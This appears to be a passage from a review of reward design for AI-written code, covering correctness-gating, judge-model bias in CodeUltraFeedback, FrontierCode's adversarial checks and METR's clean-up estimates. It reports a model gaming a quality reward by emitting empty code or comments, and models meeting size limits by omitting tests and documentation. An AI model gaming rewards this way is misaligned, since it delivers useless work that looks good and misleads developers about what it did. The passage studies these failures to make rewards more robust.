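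Models can exploit a reward for code quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes a model that learned to produce empty code or comments when its reward depended only on quality, since empty code has no style faults to penalize. Adding a reward for passing tests may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed plus a quality score between 0 and 1. An untidy program that passes half the tests and scores 0.4 for quality gets 0.9, while an empty program that passes no tests but scores 1 for quality gets 1. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* therefore recommends that, where possible, secondary rewards count only when the code works (correctness-gating).

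Researchers often measure the improvement with the same tool that supplied the reward. In CodeUltraFeedback, a project covered in *Beyond Passing Tests*, GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results. The gains were smaller when GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, so part of the apparent improvement may have been a closer match to what GPT-3.5 rates highly. This is why the human annotators in the GRPO experiment are valuable.

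A language model with a written rubric can judge things that a linter can't, such as whether a change follows the project's usual design. This seems to work reasonably well for measuring quality, but there is much less evidence for using it as a reward. The review mentions Themis, a project that trains models to score code for readability and maintainability, but found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward and then checked the results independently.

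Cognition expects models to find loopholes. Lu, Pan and colleagues have each FrontierCode task's author act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with a deliberately bad solution. They also ask Devin to look for other tricks. When training SWE-2, Cognition used earlier versions of the model to find and repair weaknesses in its automatic checks.

A model can meet a limit on the size of a change by leaving out tests and documentation. FrontierCode partly prevents this by requiring tests that fail on the original code. It uses these limits for grading rather than training, so it doesn't show what a model would do after thousands of training steps with them.

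### Cleaning up afterwards

A developer can also keep the reward unchanged and tidy the code once it works. METR estimated that tidying changes that passed the tests would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original tasks took. An AI agent could do this faster, but repeated rewriting has risks. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a project in which a model repeatedly revised code to make it more secure. The revised code was overcomplicated, and models trained on it wrote less useful code.

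A single clean-up may also not last. In Orlanski and colleagues' study, programs that started out tidier deteriorated just as fast as the others, so an agent that keeps adding features would probably need to clean up regularly.

Shortening code is riskier than shortening a Lean proof, because tests cover only some of what a program does. One of METR's tasks was to make Hypothesis accept type aliases, which are alternative names for kinds of data. The agent's code looked up what the alias stood for. The human version first checked, in several more lines, whether the user had set a special rule for that alias. Those lines could look like padding, but removing them would leave much the same code as the agent's, and only the last two test cases would catch the mistake.
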